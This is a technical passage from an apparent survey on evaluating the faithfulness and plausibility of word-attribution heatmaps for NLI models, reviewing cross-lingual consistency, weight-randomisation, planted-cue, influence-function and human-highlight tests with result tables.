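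Researchers draw different conclusions from such disagreements. Shanklin and colleagues quote one comparison of metrics that judged some of them "not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". They argue that the criteria measure different things. A faithful explanation must be accurate, but a heatmap doesn't specify a definite claim to check. Colour on *smiling* and *frowning* can mean that the label depends on these words, that these words alone are enough to produce it, or that their scores predict the effect of removing each word. Users have to choose the claim first, and the purpose of the explanation should guide their choice. Shanklin and colleagues apply this approach to the notices that American lenders must send to people they refuse credit, where regulations settle some of the choices and leave others open.

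Comprehensiveness and sufficiency suit different purposes, so a paper shouldn't report whichever one its method wins on and call the result faithfulness. For NLI, comprehensiveness is the right criterion for finding which words to edit to change a label, preferably with fluent replacements for the deleted words. Sufficiency is better for someone who wants a short piece of evidence that justifies the label to a reader. Swapping in unrelated premises is a simpler and more direct way than either to detect a model that ignores the premise.

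## Controlled tests: translations, randomised weights and known causes

Deletion tests remove words from the sentences, and it's hard to say how that should affect the label. The tests in this section make changes whose effects on a faithful heatmap are easier to predict. Translating a sentence pair should leave the heatmap roughly the same, while replacing the model's weights with random numbers should change it. If researchers train a model to base its label on a planted word, the heatmap should highlight that word.

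### The same pair in another language

Zaman and Belinkov fine-tuned two multilingual transformers, mBERT and XLM-R, on the English pairs of MNLI, with three random seeds for each. They used translated pairs from XNLI as the similar inputs that Jacovi and Goldberg's criterion requires. They compared English with Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French, which were among the languages in which both models were most accurate.

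Heatmaps in different languages can't be compared position by position, because the sentences differ in word order and length. Zaman and Belinkov therefore ran a word aligner, a program that finds which words translate each other, and gave each English word the total score of its counterparts. If the English has *8pm* and the German has *20 Uhr*, *8pm* gets the sum of the scores of *20* and *Uhr*. They then computed Spearman's rank correlation between the English heatmap and the transferred one (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation) and averaged it over pairs and languages. Random alignments gave correlations near zero.

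The table shows the results for heatmaps of the predicted label, along with deletion scores on the English pairs. The last column gives the mean average precision for a different model and dataset, BERT fine-tuned on SNLI and tested on e-SNLI. This score is high if the words that annotators marked rank near the top.

| Heatmap | Agreement across languages | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Match with human highlights |
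| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient × input, L2 | 0.72 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Length of the word's embedding | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Integrated gradients, L2 | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.63 |
| Saliency, L2 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.65 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| Integrated gradients, mean | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| Occlusion | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.55 |
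| Gradient × input, mean | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| LIME | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.41 |

The rule for combining embedding dimensions mattered more than the choice between gradient × input and integrated gradients. Zaman and Belinkov conclude that gradient × input with the L2 norm is the most faithful method and that gradient methods usually beat methods that remove words. The second conclusion is doubtful because they ran LIME with only 50 altered copies of each input and Shapley sampling with only 25 samples. Bastings and colleagues found that LIME improved when they used 1,000 copies instead of 100. With 50 copies, even two runs on the same English sentence might disagree.

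Zaman and Belinkov tested eight kinds of attribution, none of which was relevance propagation.

### Agreement for the wrong reasons

Faithful heatmaps of a sentence pair and its translation must agree if the model processes both in the same way, but not otherwise. Zaman and Belinkov support this assumption by showing that the models' final vectors for a batch of pairs are more similar to those for its translations than to those for random batches. The models therefore probably represent the two versions similarly, but they may still rely on words that don't correspond.

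The premise is weaker for languages the models handle badly. Averaged over all methods, agreement with English was between 0.36 and 0.41 for the four main languages, but 0.27 for Swahili, 0.25 for Urdu and 0.14 for Thai. Across these seven languages, agreement correlated with the models' accuracy (r = 0.83). A model that understands Thai poorly may well use different cues in Thai than in English, in which case faithful heatmaps should differ.

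Consistency isn't enough to show that a heatmap is faithful, as the second row of the table shows. The length of a word's embedding doesn't depend on the label, the other words or any layer above the embeddings, so it can't explain a decision. It still scored 0.70, higher than all but one of the gradient methods. Word frequency could be the reason. If common words such as *the* have embeddings of similar length in all five languages, ranking words by embedding length would separate them from rarer words in each language. Any heatmap that always coloured rare words would then also score well.

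This casts doubt on the winning method too, because its score contains the embedding. The square of that score is $\sum_k g_{ik}^2 x_{ik}^2$. If the gradient entries $g_{ik}$ were pure noise with the same variance $\sigma^2$ for every token, the expected value would be $\sigma^2 \sum_k x_{ik}^2$, which ranks the words by embedding length. Random gradients could therefore approach 0.70, compared with the 0.72 that the real gradients reached.

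Discarding the sign also makes it easier to get high agreement between heatmaps. Suppose three words have scores of 3, −2 and 1 in English and −3, 2 and 1 in German. The rank correlation is −1. Without the minus signs it is +1, even though each of the first two words supports the label in one language and counts against it in the other.

Zaman and Belinkov's results for guided backpropagation show how large this effect can be. That method changes the gradient only at ReLU activations, and BERT-type models use GELU, so here it is equivalent to the ordinary gradient. Its L2 results match those of saliency to four decimal places. The agreement across languages was 0.00 when Zaman and Belinkov averaged the signed entries of these gradients and 0.57 when they averaged the absolute values.

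The low agreement for signed methods, which give positive and negative scores, may come partly from the target class. If a model predicts entailment for the English pair and neutral for the French one, the two heatmaps explain different labels. Using the loss for the correct label gives both heatmaps the same target, and it raised agreement for most of the signed methods. Agreement for integrated gradients with the mean rose from 0.19 to 0.24.

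A stricter test would use only pairs that get the same label in both languages, and compute heatmaps for two target classes. The English heatmap for contradiction should match the German heatmap for contradiction more closely than the German heatmap for entailment. Embedding length would fail this test because it is the same for both classes.

### How the rankings compare

The methods' scores have a standard deviation of 0.25 in the translation test, but only 0.01 for comprehensiveness and 0.02 for sufficiency. Zaman and Belinkov infer that noise from out-of-distribution inputs hides the differences between methods in the deletion tests. Deleting the words with the longest embeddings lowered the probability about as much as deleting the words that gradient × input ranked highest, which supports their criticism. But the wider spread doesn't by itself make the translation test better if much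 of it separates unsigned scores from signed ones. Deletion tests also aren't always this insensitive. In Delaunay's tests on e-SNLI, LIME's comprehensiveness was more than three times that of random words.

Saliency agreed best with human highlights, scoring 0.653 against 0.651 for gradient × input with the L2 norm. That 0.002 gap can't support the conclusion Zaman and Belinkov draw from it, that the most plausible method differs from the most faithful one. Embedding length is a better example of plausibility and faithfulness differing, since it ranked second across languages but near the bottom on highlights.

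They also used saliency on mBERT to produce *e-XNLI*, a version of XNLI with highlighted words in all 15 languages. On a sample of 30 examples, F1 agreement between the automatic highlights and versions corrected by annotators ranged from 0.68 in Arabic to 0.85 in Russian. The dataset is unsuitable for comparing saliency with other methods, because saliency generated the highlights.

### Randomising the weights

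In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) changed the model and kept the input fixed. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the heatmaps at each step. Randomising the weights destroys what the network learned, so a heatmap that explains what it learned should change. In a second test, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, then compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

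Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation barely changed when the weights were randomised, and Adebayo and colleagues point out that its heatmaps resemble the output of an edge detector, which uses no model. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found that, on images, every method that leaves backpropagation unmodified was sensitive to random weights.

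For gradient × input and integrated gradients, the correlation with the original heatmap fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, if signs were included. The correlation stayed high when signs were ignored, and the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomised. Adebayo and colleagues attribute this to multiplying by the input, since an image multiplied by random numbers still shows its shape. In text, the embedding takes the place of the image, so the translation test has the same weakness for unsigned scores.

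If a heatmap stays the same when the model's weights are randomised, it can't explain anything the model learned. Raw attention and rollout fail at the first step, where only the output layer is randomised, because they don't use that layer. The relevance rules that Sixt and colleagues criticised, which pass on only positive contributions, are also likely to fail. Passing the test is much weaker evidence, because colours assigned by a checksum of the weights would also change completely, yet explain nothing. The relevancy maps of Chefer and colleagues use a gradient, so they can change, but how much they change on NLI is an open question. Randomising the output layer of a BERT model trained on MNLI would answer it.

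Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that a method can fail the randomised-weights test because of the task. A handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so a network with random weights may respond mostly to the digit, and a good heatmap of the trained network should highlight it too. The two heatmaps would then look alike even with a perfect method.

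To separate the method from the task, Yona and Greenfeld built images in which only part of the content matters. In one task, each image pairs two photos, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the object from the first group of classes determines the label. An untrained network's heatmaps covered both photos, while the trained network's covered only the espresso. This was true for both plain gradients and guided backpropagation, so the latter passed a version of the test it had previously failed. The evidence is mostly a few printed examples, but a few are enough for their argument. They accept that a heatmap should depend on the model, and conclude that this condition may be too weak to choose between methods.

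The criticism applies to short sentence pairs. In "The kids are frowning", a random network and a good NLI model might both respond most to *frowning*. One could follow Yona and Greenfeld by training a second model on the same pairs to answer another question, such as whether the hypothesis mentions a person. Its heatmaps should highlight *kids* instead.

### Random output layers on text transformers

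In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) ran a milder version of the weight test on BERT, RoBERTa and their distilled versions, randomising only the layers on top of the fine-tuned transformer. The models classified the sentiment of news headlines and film reviews, or a person's profession from a biography, but were not tested on NLI. The researchers also trained a second model with different starting values for those top layers, as a baseline for how similar the heatmaps of two good models are.

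The table shows how much the top 25% of tokens in two heatmaps overlap. Overlap is the number of shared tokens divided by the number that appear in either set, given as a percentage and averaged over four models and four datasets. Gradient methods use the L2 norm, and SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input.

| Heatmap | Two trained models | Trained model and random output layers |
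| --- | --- | --- |
| Saliency | 68 | 69 |
| SmoothGrad | 67 | 64 |
| Integrated gradients | 56 | 50 |
| KernelSHAP | 65 | 29 |

Two random choices of a quarter of the tokens would overlap by about 14%. Saliency heatmaps therefore barely changed when the output layers were randomised, while KernelSHAP's changed a lot. The comparison isn't entirely fair to saliency, because the trained and random models share the same fine-tuned transformer, whereas the two trained models each have their own. But the result makes sense, because the output layers determine which label a change in the transformer's final vector favours, and the norm of the gradient discards that direction. A saliency heatmap of BERT probably shows which words affect the final vector, but little about why the model chose one label over another.

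*More Than Words* (2021) repeated these tests, scoring whole sentences instead of tokens. With SHAP, sentence heatmaps distinguished the trained model from the random one better than token heatmaps did in 10 of 12 cases, but they had no such advantage with integrated gradients. An SNLI pair has only two sentences, so scoring whole sentences is of little use there.

Zafar and colleagues report as a second failure that all the methods beat random scores in a deletion test, even for the model with random output layers. This shouldn't count against the methods, because a faithful heatmap should identify the words a network's output depends on, even if the network is random. The researchers' advice to report deletion scores for an untrained model is still sound, because a good score alone doesn't show that the model learned anything sensible.

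### Planted causes

The surest way to know why a model chose a label is to train it to follow a known rule, as Bastings and colleagues did with artificial tokens. They enlarged the training data by 20% with texts that followed the rule, and models trained on this data were almost always right on test texts that also followed it. Models trained on the original data scored 50% on the same test texts, which is chance, so nothing else in the texts indicated the label.

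The L2 norm of BERT's gradient found a single planted token 99% of the time, as the table of gradient variants showed. Two harder rules are closer to NLI because the label depends on two tokens together. In the first, a token indicates the label only if a second, special token is also present. In the second, the order of two tokens determines the label. The table gives the share of planted tokens that ranked in the top two.

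| Model and heatmap | Context: SST2 | Context: IMDB | Context: Toxicity | Order: SST2 | Order: IMDB | Order: Toxicity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT, gradient, L2 | 99% | 87% | 99% | 100% | 96% | 100% |
| BERT, LIME with 3,000 copies | 88% | 77% | 59% | 77% | 71% | 78% |
| BERT, integrated gradients, mask baseline | 58% | 62% | 50% | 71% | 61% | 47% |
| BERT, gradient × input | 58% | 35% | 43% | 31% | 50% | 47% |
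| LSTM, gradient, L2 | 50% | 50% | 54% | 51% | 52% | 56% |
| LSTM, gradient × input | 76% | 35% | 68% | 92% | 81% | 88% |

On BERT, the plain gradient norm found both tokens almost every time. On the LSTM, it found only about half of them. Gradient × input did poorly on BERT but usually did better than the gradient norm on the LSTM. For the LSTM on Toxicity, a reader of the gradient heatmap would have to go down to rank 26 on average to see both tokens of the context rule. Gradient × input had found the single token in the LSTM every time, so a method that finds an easy shortcut may still miss a harder one.

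Bastings and colleagues recommend the gradient norm for checking whether a simple combination of tokens determines BERT's label. This is the best evidence for any gradient heatmap of BERT, and it fits the results from random output layers. A norm can identify influential words well while indicating little about which label they support.

The protocol doesn't test whether a method also highlights unusual tokens that the model ignores. The models trained on the original data would be a good control, because the planted tokens don't help them. If the gradient norm ranked those tokens first in these models too, the 99% would be weaker evidence of faithfulness. The planted rules are also perfectly reliable, whereas a real cue such as *not* only makes contradiction more likely.

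### A cause taken from grammar

Arras and colleagues tested relevance propagation on subject-verb agreement. In "The keys to the cabinet are", *keys* is the reason for choosing *are* over *is*. They collected 29,000 examples from real text, identified each subject with a parser, and explained the difference between the logits of the two verb forms. They tested AttnLRP, LRP with constant attention, and ALTI-Logit, which also treats attention weights as constants but doesn't trace the feed-forward networks' contributions back to the words.

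The table gives the percentage of correct predictions in which at least one of the two highest-scoring tokens belonged to the subject.

| Heatmap | BERT-base | BERT-large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 86.7 | 88.5 | 69.0 | 61.4 |
| AttnLRP | 77.5 | 64.1 | 70.5 | 77.9 | 88.4 | 88.5 |
| LRP, constant attention | 68.8 | 56.0 | 73.8 | 82.3 | 69.0 | 74.7 |
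| Gradient | 77.5 | 55.5 | 59.2 | 57.9 | 28.3 | 27.5 |
| Gradient × input | 29.2 | 21.2 | 26.2 | 32.1 | 36.5 | 37.7 |
| Random | 8.0 | 8.0 | 27.7 | 27.7 | 24.1 | 24.1 |

AttnLRP did best on BERT-large and Llama and tied with the gradient on BERT-base. ALTI-Logit did best on GPT-2, where LRP with constant attention also beat AttnLRP. Arras and colleagues can't explain why the ranking of methods depends on the model family, so for now a good result on GPT-2 is weak evidence about BERT.

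The gradient was barely better than random on Llama, but in Basu and Chakraborty's deletion tests on e-SNLI, the gradient for a Llama 3.2 model beat random word sets 83.7% of the time. The tasks and procedures differ, so the results don't strictly conflict, but a paper that reported only one of them would mislead readers about the method.

Arras and colleagues also checked the signs, counting a token as correct if it was part of the subject and had a positive score, or was outside it and had a zero or negative score. Random scores would be right for 50% of tokens. Gradient × input was right for 50 to 61%, and the relevance methods for less than half. They conclude that this measure rests on a wrong assumption, since other words can legitimately support the verb form, but in either case a positive score doesn't identify a word as the cause.

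The subject is the correct reason under the rules of grammar, but nobody planted it as a cue, and the model may have used something else. In "These keys to the cabinets are", *these* and *cabinets* are also plural. If the model relied on *these*, a faithful heatmap would lose points. The task also has no second sentence to compare with the first, so it provides little evidence about whether constant attention hides half of a comparison in NLI.

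Arras and colleagues left out the first version of the relevancy map because it enforces conservation only by rescaling and Achtibat and colleagues had observed numerical instabilities. Neither Bastings and colleagues nor Zaman and Belinkov included relevancy maps, so the case for those maps still depends mostly on deletion tests.

### Shortcuts in NLI data

NLI datasets contain unintended shortcuts. The best known is that the hypothesis alone often reveals the label, because crowdworkers fell into habits when they wrote contradictions. On visual entailment, for example, the hypothesis-only model performed almost as well as the best model that saw the photo.

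Heatmaps are well suited to this kind of cue when it is a word such as *not*. If a model ignores the premise, the premise should be blank in the heatmap. One could run a controlled test of this by shuffling the premises among the training pairs, so that only the hypothesis predicts the label. After checking that changing the premise doesn't change the trained model's answers, one would count any relevance on premise words as error.

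Word overlap is a different kind of shortcut, which RoBERTa used on MNLI to choose entailment over neutral. In 2019, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built the HANS dataset to detect models that rely on it. All the hypothesis words in its 30,000 pairs also occur in the premise, but only half of the pairs are entailments. Four models that did well on MNLI predicted entailment for far more than half.

A model that counts shared words would predict that the premise "The child behind the man is smiling" entails the hypothesis "The man is smiling", even though it is the child who is smiling. The evidence for this prediction is that each hypothesis word has a match in the premise. That is a fact about pairs of words and about the whole hypothesis, so no single word, such as *man* or *smiling*, is evidence for entailment on its own.

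A heatmap has to divide this fact among the words, and the result depends on arbitrary choices. Deleting *smiling* from the hypothesis leaves "The man is", whose words all occur in the premise, so overlap stays at 100% and *smiling* gets a score of zero. Replacing *smiling* with a mask token instead leaves only three of the four hypothesis words with a match, so *smiling* gets a positive score. Deleting it from the premise also leaves three of four. The same model could therefore appear to rely on the premise alone if words are deleted, or on both sentences if they are masked.

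Bastings and colleagues restricted their tests to lexical shortcuts partly for this reason. They doubt that a person could recognise even a simple grammatical rule from a dozen highlighted words. Their protocol could still test the simplest relation between sentences. An experimenter would insert one artificial token into the premise and another into the hypothesis, then label the pair entailment if the tokens match and contradiction if they differ. Neither token alone would predict the label, so a faithful heatmap would have to highlight both. The test would also show whether LRP with constant attention highlights only one of them.

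### Heatmaps against influential training examples

Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions*, suspected that word scores are unsuitable for NLI and compared them with another kind of explanation. An influence function estimates how much each training example contributed to a prediction. For training example $x_i$ and test input $x$, the influence is

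$$I_i = \nabla_\theta L(x)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(x_i)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $L(x)$ is the loss for the label the model predicted, $L(x_i)$ is the loss on the training example, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. A positive value means that without the example, the model would be less confident in its prediction.

The theory behind the formula assumes a convex loss, but BERT's loss isn't convex, so Han and colleagues first checked the formula by retraining. Their NLI model was BERT-base trained on 10,000 MNLI pairs, with neutral and contradiction merged into one label. Removing the 10% of training pairs with the most positive influence lowered the model's confidence by 11.62 points on average, while removing a random 10% changed it by 0.13.

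They then computed gradient × input for 50 film-review sentences and 30 HANS pairs. They removed one token from each, recomputed the influences, and counted how many of the ten most influential training examples stayed the same.

| Removed token | Film reviews | HANS pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most positive score | 65.2% | 46.0% |
| Most negative score | 75.6% | 33.0% |
| Median score | 84.2% | 79.3% |

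Han and colleagues expected that removing the token with the most positive score would cause the biggest change, because that token supposedly supports the prediction most. This held for film reviews, but in HANS, removing the most negative token caused a bigger change. In another comparison, training reviews that contained the most positive token had more influence than others, but the trend was reversed in NLI. Han and colleagues conclude that explanations based on token scores and those based on the influence of training examples agree on sentiment but disagree on NLI.

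The disagreement is only about the sign of the scores. In HANS, removing the highest- or lowest-scoring token changed the list far more than removing the median one, so the size of the score did identify tokens that matter. Gradient × input also got the sign wrong half the time in Liu and colleagues' tests on transformers, which suggests a problem with this method on BERT as much as with NLI. The comparison also can't settle which explanation is wrong, and 30 pairs is a small sample.

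Influential training examples can reveal a relation that word scores can't express. For a HANS pair that rewrites "The manager was encouraged by the secretary" in the active voice, all the most influential training pairs shared many words between premise and hypothesis, often in a different order. One of them paired "Inverse price caps" with "Inward caps on price", labelled entailment. Han and colleagues suspect that the model relied on word overlap and didn't understand the passive.

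To measure this, they fitted a quadratic curve to each training pair's influence as a function of its overlap. A high coefficient means that the strongest influences, positive or negative, come from pairs with high overlap. The average coefficient was 0.0033 on HANS and 0.00065 on 50 ordinary MNLI pairs. It was almost the same for HANS pairs that the model predicted to be entailments and for those it predicted not to be. Han and colleagues take this to mean that the model detects the overlap in both cases, but it could also mean that training pairs which resemble the test pair have more influence, regardless of what the model bases its prediction on. Han and colleagues acknowledge that finding a cue in the influential examples is necessary but not sufficient for concluding that the model used it.

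Han and colleagues also negated the hypotheses of HANS entailments, changing "The lawyers saw the professor" to "The lawyers did not see the professor". The overlap coefficient fell from 0.00305 to 0.00053, and the negation coefficient rose from −0.00113 to 0.00027. They interpret this as competition between two cues. But *did*, *not* and *see* don't occur in the premise, so the edit also reduces the overlap from five words out of five to four out of seven. That alone might explain why the overlap coefficient fell.

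## Agreement with human highlights and usefulness to people

Researchers also measure the plausibility of heatmaps by comparing them with the words that people consider the reason for a label. For NLI, they usually use the highlights in e-SNLI, so the scores depend heavily on what its annotators were allowed to mark.

### How annotators marked e-SNLI

For *e-SNLI*, Camburu and colleagues showed crowdworkers an SNLI pair with its correct label. Each worker highlighted the words they considered essential for that label, then wrote an explanation using them. The instructions told workers to focus on what was not obvious and to ignore parts of the premise that the hypothesis repeats, and included a rule for each label.

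| Label | Marking rule |
| --- | --- |
| Entailment | At least one word in the premise |
| Contradiction | At least one word in each sentence |
| Neutral | Words in the hypothesis only |

Under the neutral rule, any colour on the premise counts as an error. For example, the premise might be "A boy ate an apple" and the hypothesis "A boy ate a Fuji apple". A model that compares the sentences has to use *apple* in the premise to detect that the variety is missing, but annotators couldn't mark that word. If another model answers neutral just because the hypothesis contains *Fuji*, a faithful heatmap of that model would get a perfect score. For contradictions the bias is reversed, because a faithful heatmap of a model that doesn't use the premise will always miss at least one highlight.

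The instruction about repeated words matters most for entailment. A model that counts shared words relies on the words that annotators were told to ignore, so a faithful heatmap should agree poorly with the human highlights. The highlights also justify the correct label, whatever the model predicted. If the model predicts entailment when the correct label is contradiction, a heatmap of that prediction need not match the words that justify contradiction.

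The highlights are incomplete too. Camburu and colleagues checked 1,000 of the written explanations and found an error rate of 19.55% for entailment, against 9.38% for contradiction and 7.26% for neutral. Workers often gave only one of several reasons for an entailment, whereas one reason was enough for the other two labels. If the hypothesis says the kids are "frowning and crying", an annotator may have marked only *frowning*, and a heatmap that also colours *crying* loses precision. Annotators can also mark too much. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) found that, in another set of NLI annotations, the written explanations mentioned only 57% of the highlighted words on average, and many highlights covered whole clauses.

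e-SNLI has one annotation for each training pair and three for each validation or test pair. According to the thesis *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), the 6,325 workers wrote an average of 86 explanations each, with a standard deviation of 403. The original paper gives the average as 860, but that would imply far more explanations than the dataset contains. With a spread that large, a small group of workers must have produced much of the data, so a heatmap is judged partly on how well it matches their habits.

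### Attention against LIME and Anchors

*Generating Token-Level Explanations for Natural Language Inference* (Thorne et al., 2019) tested how well several methods recover these highlights. Its model encoded each sentence separately with an LSTM, compared the sentences using attention, and labelled about 81% of SNLI pairs correctly. The simplest method marked every word whose attention weight exceeded a threshold. The paper compared it with LIME and with Anchors, which looks for a set of words that keeps the prediction the same while other words change. Both ran once on the premise and once on the hypothesis, so neither altered both sentences at once.

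The table gives token-level F1 on the test pairs, counting a word as highlighted if any annotator marked it. The first row is calculated from the share of words that annotators marked, 18.5% in the premise and 35.2% in the hypothesis.

| Method | Premise F1 | Hypothesis F1 | Seconds per pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mark every word | about 31 | about 52 | – |
| Attention above a threshold | 19.6 | 39.9 | 0.01 |
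| Attention with extra training terms | 22.2 | 57.8 | – |
| Anchors | 27.1 | 58.0 | 10 |
| LIME | 53.7 | 61.6 | 64 |
| Tagger trained on the highlights | 55.7 | 65.4 | 0.02 |

On both the premise and the hypothesis, plain attention did worse than marking every word. LIME was the only method that did well on the premise without learning from the highlights. On the hypothesis, it beat marking every word by less than 10 points.

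The extra training terms discourage the network from spreading its attention evenly, push it to attend strongly to at least one word in each sentence, and push the smallest weight towards zero. They raised F1 on the hypothesis by 18 points without using any human highlights. However, one term makes an exception for the premise of neutral pairs, and that exception copies e-SNLI's marking rule. Training with these terms also produces a different network, so the higher score doesn't mean that attention explains the original network any better.

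The trained tagger scored highest, but Thorne and colleagues noticed that it favoured words that annotators often highlighted, such as *man*, *woman*, *dog* and *people*, over the words that mattered in a particular pair. So a method can score well on this test by learning annotators' habits.

Nguyen, Gravier and Sébillot (2025), in *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders*, obtained a similarly poor result for attention in a BiLSTM, using only e-SNLI's entailment pairs. Their network compares each word of one sentence with a vector that summarises the other. They also built a simple baseline that does not use the classifier's decision. It scores each word by summing the similarities between its embedding and those of the words in the other sentence, leaving out stop words such as *the*.

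The rival map's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.52 with the human highlights. Nguyen and colleagues then used that map as a reference and measured how well the highlights and the attention weights matched it, using the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance. For cut-offs from 0.5 to 0.9, the area was 0.63 to 0.65 for the highlights and 0.52 to 0.57 for attention. Most of the attention fell on determiners, punctuation and the like. The rival map's success casts doubt on the test, because the map has nothing to do with the model's decision but matched the human highlights better than the model's own attention did.

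### An explainer that learns from deletions

In *Explaining Text Matching on Neural Natural Language Inference*, Kim, Jang and Allan (2020) replaced e-SNLI's single kind of highlight with three tags. A premise word is a *match* if the reader needs it to infer something in the hypothesis, and a hypothesis word is a *match* if its meaning follows from the premise. Hypothesis words that don't follow are tagged *mismatch*, and words that make the two sentences incompatible are tagged *conflict*. Annotators tagged 700 MNLI pairs for each tag and agreed fairly well (a kappa of 0.74, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance).

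They then trained BERT-base to predict these tags without using any human tags. For each training pair, they deleted 20 random stretches of text and recorded how the three label probabilities changed. The stretch whose deletion lowered the contradiction probability most, with a penalty for long stretches, became the training target for *conflict*. They chose targets for *match* and *mismatch* in the same way, using the entailment and neutral probabilities. BERT learned NLI and the tags together, and its NLI accuracy hardly changed (84.5%, compared with 84.4% without the tags).

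The table gives mean average precision against the human tags. Kim and colleagues evaluated *match* only on premises and *mismatch* only on hypotheses.

| Method | Conflict | Match | Mismatch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 0.431 | 0.673 | 0.623 |
| Rare words first | 0.504 | 0.710 | 0.609 |
| Gradient × input | 0.486 | 0.703 | 0.639 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.582 | 0.744 | 0.689 |
| LIME | 0.618 | 0.777 | 0.731 |
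| Saliency | 0.733 | 0.793 | 0.761 |
| Trained explainer | 0.723 | 0.903 | 0.830 |

Saliency needs only one run of the network, and it ranked conflict words slightly better than the trained explainer. It also matched human highlights best in Zaman and Belinkov's comparison, although another method did best in their cross-language test. Gradient × input ranked conflict words no better than simply ranking words by rarity.

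A further experiment casts some doubt on what the trained explainer explains. Kim and colleagues trained a separate BERT, which had not learned NLI, on the same deletion targets. It scored 0.640 on conflict, 0.890 on match and 0.791 on mismatch, beating LIME on all three tags, even though LIME queries the NLI model about the pair it is explaining. The separate network must have learned which words usually matter to the NLI model. Explanations like these smooth out the model's quirks, which probably helps agreement with people, but someone looking for errors in one prediction may want to see the quirks.

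Kim and colleagues also report an F1 of 0.660 for hypothesis words on e-SNLI, higher than Thorne and colleagues' 0.616 for LIME. But the recall is 1.000 and the precision only 0.492. Kim and colleagues chose the threshold that maximised F1, and the perfect recall suggests that this threshold marked nearly every hypothesis word. If so, annotators highlighted about half the hypothesis words in Kim and colleagues' data, compared with 35.2% in Thorne and colleagues' data, and the two F1 scores are not comparable.

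### Should a good heatmap agree with people?

It is reasonable to compare heatmaps with human highlights. A heatmap full of commas and determiners is hard for people to understand, and so hard to use. An accurate model may well rely on the same words as people, so a method that never finds those words looks suspect. *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference* (2021) trained a model's attention on human explanations and recovered the hypothesis highlights with an F1 score 3.1 points higher than earlier methods. The paper contrasts its approach with that of Kim and colleagues, which did not improve NLI performance. If steering a model towards the highlighted words improves its performance, those words carry evidence that a good model can use.

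The argument against judging heatmaps by their agreement with human highlights is that heatmaps are most needed for models that get the right answer for a bad reason, and those heatmaps should look wrong. Suppose annotators marked *smiling* and *frowning* in the contradiction about the children. One model compares the two words, and another takes a shortcut and reacts only to *frowning*. A faithful method marks both words for the first model, for an F1 of 1, and only *frowning* for the second, for an F1 of 0.67, so it averages 0.83. A method that always marks both words averages 1, even though it hides the shortcut.

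We therefore can't use agreement with human highlights to rank methods by faithfulness unless we already know that the model reasons as people do. Basu and Chakraborty found no detectable correlation between agreement and faithfulness on e-SNLI. Chefer and colleagues' relevancy map came first in their comparison with annotated film reviews, but that comparison has the same limitation. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) treats faithfulness, plausibility and utility (whether an explanation helps someone achieve a goal) as separate qualities, and warns that persuasive but unfaithful explanations can give users unjustified confidence.

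I'd go further for one use of the highlights.

Once a method has passed a controlled test on a given kind of model, poor agreement with human highlights is evidence about the model. For example, if a faithful heatmap assigns little relevance to *smiling*, there is good reason to suspect that the model is using a shortcut.

### Single words, word pairs and pairs of phrases

People explain an entailment or contradiction by relating parts of the two sentences, so pair scores might suit them better than word scores. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) compared word scores, pair scores and scores for pairs of spans (stretches of consecutive words). It used BERT-base and BART-base, an encoder-decoder model, on SNLI and on FEVER, where the model checks a claim against evidence. The word scores came from Shapley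 values, attention and integrated gradients, and the pair scores came from related methods. An algorithm formed the spans by grouping words with strong pair scores, then averaged the scores within each group.

A pair of spans contains more words than a single highlight, which would give it an unfair advantage in most tests. Sun and colleagues therefore let every explanation use as many distinct words as the top span pairs did. They made 12 comparisons, one for each combination of two models, two datasets and three base methods.

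In the deletion tests, Sun and colleagues masked words and counted how often the predicted label changed. Single words had the best comprehensiveness in 7 of 12 comparisons, and word pairs in the other 5. Span pairs had the best sufficiency in 7. They suggest that spans include context words that don't drive the prediction but make the remaining text more coherent.

Agreement with annotators was measured on a dataset in which people had marked related spans. The table gives average precision in percent for BERT on SNLI.

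| Explanation | Shapley | Attention | Integrated gradients | Random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Span pairs, as pairs | 30.2 | 57.4 | 39.4 | 33.8 |
| Word pairs, as pairs | 29.0 | 37.0 | 35.1 | 23.4 |
| Span pairs, as separate words | 75.6 | 78.3 | 76.5 | 77.0 |
| Word pairs, as separate words | 74.9 | 79.6 | 73.2 | 75.0 |
| Single words | 75.5 | 77.6 | 70.7 | 76.3 |

For separate words, the methods score high, but random choices score about as high. Only the scores for whole pairs distinguish the methods clearly. On those, attention-based spans beat random spans by 24 points, which is evidence that they resemble the relations people mark. Spans from Shapley values did slightly worse than random ones.

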